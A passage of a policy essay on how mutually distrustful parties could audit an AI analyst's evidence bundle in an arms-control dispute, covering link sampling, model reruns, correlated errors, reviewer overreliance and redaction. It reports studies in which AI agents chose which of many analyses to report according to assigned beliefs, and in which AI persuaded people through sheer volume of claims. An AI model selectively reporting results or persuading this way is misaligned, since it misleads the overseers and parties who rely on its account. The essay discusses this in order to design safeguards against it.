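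People are also answerable in ways that a model is not. The Board can question a country officer, compare the answers with earlier statements and hold the officer responsible for a careless finding. If a named human analyst must approve the AI analyst's draft, that person's reasons also become part of the judgment. The agency could ask the human analyst to record a provisional view and the main reasons for it before opening the draft, so that an auditor can see whether the draft changed that view.

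## Checking a bundle when the reviewers distrust each other

An agency can test its own AI analyst, but a state under suspicion has little reason to believe the agency's account of the results. In the workshop case, the accused state may think that the agency wrote the bundle to please the accusers, while the accusers may think that it softened the bundle to avoid a quarrel. The IAEA's internal reviews can't settle this, because everyone who reads the full reasoning works for the agency. Both sides need an audit they can carry out without taking each other's word for anything. It could go in this order:

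1. Agree on the question and the standard of proof before anyone opens the bundle.
2. Check a random sample of its links, meaning its citations and inference steps.
3. Run the analysis again with a model that another party has chosen.
4. Have people who have not read the bundle search for evidence it leaves out.
5. Record any remaining dissent next to the finding.

### Agreeing on the question first

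Reviewers can answer "Did the workshop convert uranium between these two dates?" from evidence, whereas a question as broad as "Is the state complying?" lets each side move to a new topic when it loses an argument. The parties also have to fix the thresholds, such as the 20% for requesting access and the 90% for declaring a breach in the earlier example, before they see the result. Once they know the bundle's figure is 25%, each will prefer the threshold that gives the outcome it wants.

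Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how a dispute over standards can block a treaty. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban required on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismological findings. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban also pointed out, correctly, that a state could muffle an explosion in a large cavity. But how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones.

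### How many links to check

Suppose that 5% of the links in a large bundle are bad. A randomly chosen link is sound with a probability of 0.95, so the chance that *n* random checks find at least one bad link is:

chance of finding a bad link = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, 0.95ⁿ has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The auditor therefore needs 59 checks. The number rises quickly as bad links become rarer:

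| Share of bad links | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the bundle makes little difference to the number of checks needed. If 20 of 400 links are bad, 55 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a bundle ten times as long with the same share of bad links needs only a few more. If 59 checked links are all sound, the parties have good evidence that fewer than 5% of the bundle's links are bad, but not that all of them are sound. A bundle with 1% bad links would pass the same test 55% of the time.

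No party should choose the sample. The parties can first record the bundle's hash, so that nobody can repair it afterwards. Each then picks a long secret number and gives the others its hash. Once everyone has shared a hash, the parties reveal their numbers and add them up, and a program uses the total to select which links to check. As long as one party chose its number at random, no other party can steer the selection.

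The draw also needs a complete list of links. *FactReview* (2026), which tests an AI tool for reviewing scientific papers, had ten graduate students list the claims in 36 papers. On average, they found 68.3% of the claims in a pooled list, while the tool found 88.1%. A link that nobody lists cannot be drawn, so the bundle's writers should number every link themselves.

Sampling also protects secrets. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a formal model of audits by random spot-check, notes that checking everything would amount to complete disclosure. With sampling, a party opens 59 sources instead of 400. It must still be prepared to open any of the 400, and the auditor should count a refusal as a bad link. Otherwise, the party could refuse to open the sources for links it knows are bad.

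### One decisive link, and evidence that is missing

The calculation treats all links as equally important. If a bundle has 400 links and only the one to the supplier's document (E3) is bad, 59 checks have a 15% chance of finding it. Raising that to 95% would take 380 checks. The auditor should therefore check every link that the removal test shows to be important and sample only from the rest.

Checking a sample of the links, however large, cannot reveal omitted evidence. An auditor could find all 400 links sound and still not learn that the analysts left out ten clean swipes.

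Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much selection a finished report can conceal. For each of four questions, they gave AI agents the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous, and varied only a short paragraph stating what the agent believed. One question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between their reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between 42 human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

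An AI reviewer passed 137 of these 160 reports, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. The reviewers worked from summaries about as detailed as a typical publication, and the human experts often disagreed with each other. The logs, however, showed that results were nearly identical in the first round, drifted apart as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which result to report. An auditor therefore needs the log of every run, including the runs the analyst discarded.

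Miao and colleagues also propose the "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having many AI agents analyse the data and recording all the results. If a bundle's estimate for secret conversion is 60%, and only 2 of 100 such runs reach 60% or more, the m-value is 2%. The bundle could still be right, but its writers would have to explain why their analysis was better than the other 98. It may be possible to map the alternative analyses with fewer agent runs. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) replaces 450 agent runs per dataset with eight specialised sessions per paper, which list the points of choice once so that each agent need not rediscover them.

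### Running the analysis with another party's model

In a rerun, each side gives its own model the same sources, but the instructions matter at least as much as the model. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets by four models. An AI auditor with access to the full logs accepted two thirds of them. Among the accepted analyses, the share that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instruction and one that openly encouraged a search for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Beliefs had a clearer effect on Miao's agents, perhaps because those agents had ten rounds of exploration in which to act on their beliefs.

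Instructions can just as easily make a model favour one country. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models from different countries to choose between two states' accounts of disputed historical events. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all of them favoured China in almost every comparison. The parties should therefore exchange the complete instructions for their models, run both models under both sets, and put all four results in the bundle.

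Without such instructions, a model's country of origin may be a poor predictor of which side it favours. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one country to another. When the choice was between the United States and China, American and Chinese models tended to favour the same country. The test measured refusals rather than judgments about evidence, but a state that insists on a model from its own country may still get less protection than it expects.

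Two rival models may agree only because they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have known some of the answers from training.

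Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, their agreement on an answer raises the chance that it is right from 80% to 94%. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, agreement raises the chance only to about 88%.

How alike the models are is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on which models and questions researchers include and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. Independent models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students can miss the same hard questions without copying from each other.

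The parties can at least choose a second model that behaves differently from the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended questions, singly and in pairs. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. On separate tests, the pairs with the most similar texts scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, where 0 is chance, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs in this way. A careful choice might therefore roughly halve the overlap in errors beyond chance, but would not remove it.

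### Searching for what the bundle leaves out

Two teams that search the agency's files separately can estimate how much both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that the first team finds 40 relevant documents and the second finds 30, and that 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's documents, so it probably found about half of all the relevant ones:

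estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 documents, which leaves about 10 that neither has seen. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all the documents are equally easy to find. If both teams rely on models that tend to miss the same documents, their lists will overlap more. With 28 documents in common, the estimated total falls to 43, and the teams would conclude that they had missed only one. One team should therefore search without AI or with a very different model, and the two teams should start from opposite suspicions. The method also estimates only what is in the files, so it can't account for samples that nobody took.

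### Recording dissent

Reviewers should write down their judgments before they hear each other's. If they still disagree after discussion, each dissenter should record which link they dispute, what figure they would use instead, and what evidence would change their mind. The OPCW's experience with the leaked Douma assessment shows the harm in leaving out a dissenting analysis.

A party could also abuse this right by filing hundreds of objections to make a sound finding look doubtful. Daley expects "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" in talks on AI limits. He proposes that objectors test their doubts against threat models agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. An audit could similarly require reviewers to show how much each objection changes the result. Objections with little effect, such as one that lowers the probability of conversion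 from 25% to 24%, can go in an annex.

### What explanations and citations do to reviewers

The sampling calculation assumes that reviewers recognise bad links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often they adopted its wrong answers.

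| Shown with the wrong answer | Share who adopted it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% |

An evidence bundle resembles the last row, which is hardly better than the first. When participants were given sources, only about a quarter clicked on one. Participants were less likely to adopt a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so software that highlights contradictions might help reviewers more than a longer explanation would.

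Citations can also increase trust without supporting the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer to its evidence, much as a bundle does. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but they did not rely on the AI significantly less in their own writing. They had limited time and were new to the tool, so practice might change the result.

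The order and choice of material seem to matter more than the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual statements with ten levels of AI help, from none to a full argument with a verdict. On the 280 statements the AI was least sure about, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and did no worse than without help when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor harmed accuracy. Once the reviewers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full argument with a verdict and a confidence score lowered their accuracy.

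For a bundle, this suggests giving reviewers the sources first, having them record a judgment, and only then showing them the AI analyst's reasoning. The parties can also measure how often their reviewers catch false links by planting some in a copy of the bundle. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted links, then when 5% of links are bad, they will detect only 3.5%, and the sample has to grow from 59 links to 85.

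### When the bundle argues well

A fluent bundle may persuade reviewers for reasons unrelated to its evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published June 2026). On political issues, the AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In a separate experiment, it raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

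The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in messages that averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when the AI was misleading them. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other side had lied was 0.05.

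The participants were online volunteers discussing British policy. The effect may be smaller on auditors, who are trained and work from a file, but nobody has tested this. Some precautions would still be easy to take. The bundle's summary could contain only the claims that support the conclusion, with the rest in a numbered annex for sampling. Reviewers could put questions to the AI analyst in writing and receive short answers, with a source for each claim. A pause before the vote might also help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though they did not measure it after a few weeks.

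### Sources that one side will not show

A redacted bundle shows every claim and inference step but replaces each secret source with a hash and a short description. Because of the hash, the owner cannot swap the source later unnoticed. The owner should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a reader who suspects that a short document names a particular informant could hash likely versions of the text until one matched.

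Even a redacted text reveals some information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debates between AI systems mathematically and shows that, under certain conditions, accurate transcripts reveal more and more about a hidden fact as they accumulate. Breaking off an exchange can also reveal information. Shorter exchanges or rounded figures might reveal less, but could also make errors harder to find. For example, "between 20% and 30%" reveals less than "25%" but gives an auditor less to check.

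Ideally, the owner could give a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that a secret source supports a claim without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains why this is difficult when the check depends on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. Earlier work found limits on quick proofs in such cases, even without secrecy. Deciding whether a supplier's letter looks genuine is a judgment of this kind.

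The usual alternative is a cleared intermediary, a person or panel that both sides allow to read the secret sources. The intermediary could carry out the 59 checks and report only how many links failed. Daley proposes such a panel for sensitive assessments, which would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. However, if one side stops trusting the panel, it cannot check the panel's work.

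An AI system might replace the panel. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and release only a verdict, but they add that this depends on favourable advances in AI. The system could run on "confidential computing" hardware, which hides data from whoever operates the machine. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues that the people whose data such a system handles should be able to inspect everything it discloses. In the workshop case, this inspection would reassure the accused state that no plant secrets were leaking. But if the state could read the verdicts on individual links, it would also learn which of its documents the reviewers doubted.

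Some sources will never be shown to any panel. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include national intelligence among six ways to check an AI agreement, and note that third parties find it harder to verify. The bundle can give the result with and without such a source. Suppose a government has an informant whose report is six times as likely if the workshop carried out conversion as if it did not. The report would raise the probability of conversion from 25% to 67%. Both figures are above the 20% threshold for requesting access and below the 90% threshold for declaring a breach, so the parties can decide without settling whether the informant exists. A report 40 times as likely under conversion would raise the probability to 93%. The judges should probably refuse to find a breach in that case, because the finding would depend on a report that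 most of them could not see. They could still use the report to decide where inspectors should look.

### Who would carry out the audit

In most arms-control treaties, the parties inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several states, the parties ran 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty ran 26%, and an existing outside body ran 21%.

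Institutions ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for one state to challenge another, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in hostile situations. That is plausible, but challenge inspections are also concentrated in treaties with many members, which are more likely to have an institution. The figures are counts of mechanisms rather than inspections, and do not show which kind of mechanism caught more violations.

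Daley's proposal for AI falls between the two models. It would require the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request limited access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

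Part of this work could come closer to a certificate than most nuclear judgments do. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could rerun part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust, then compare the results. Such a centre would be hard to set up, and the rerun would not reveal computation on undeclared chips. To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

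Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use also show how quickly a country could expand its computing and where its bottlenecks are. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. He would therefore let the inspected state verify what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.
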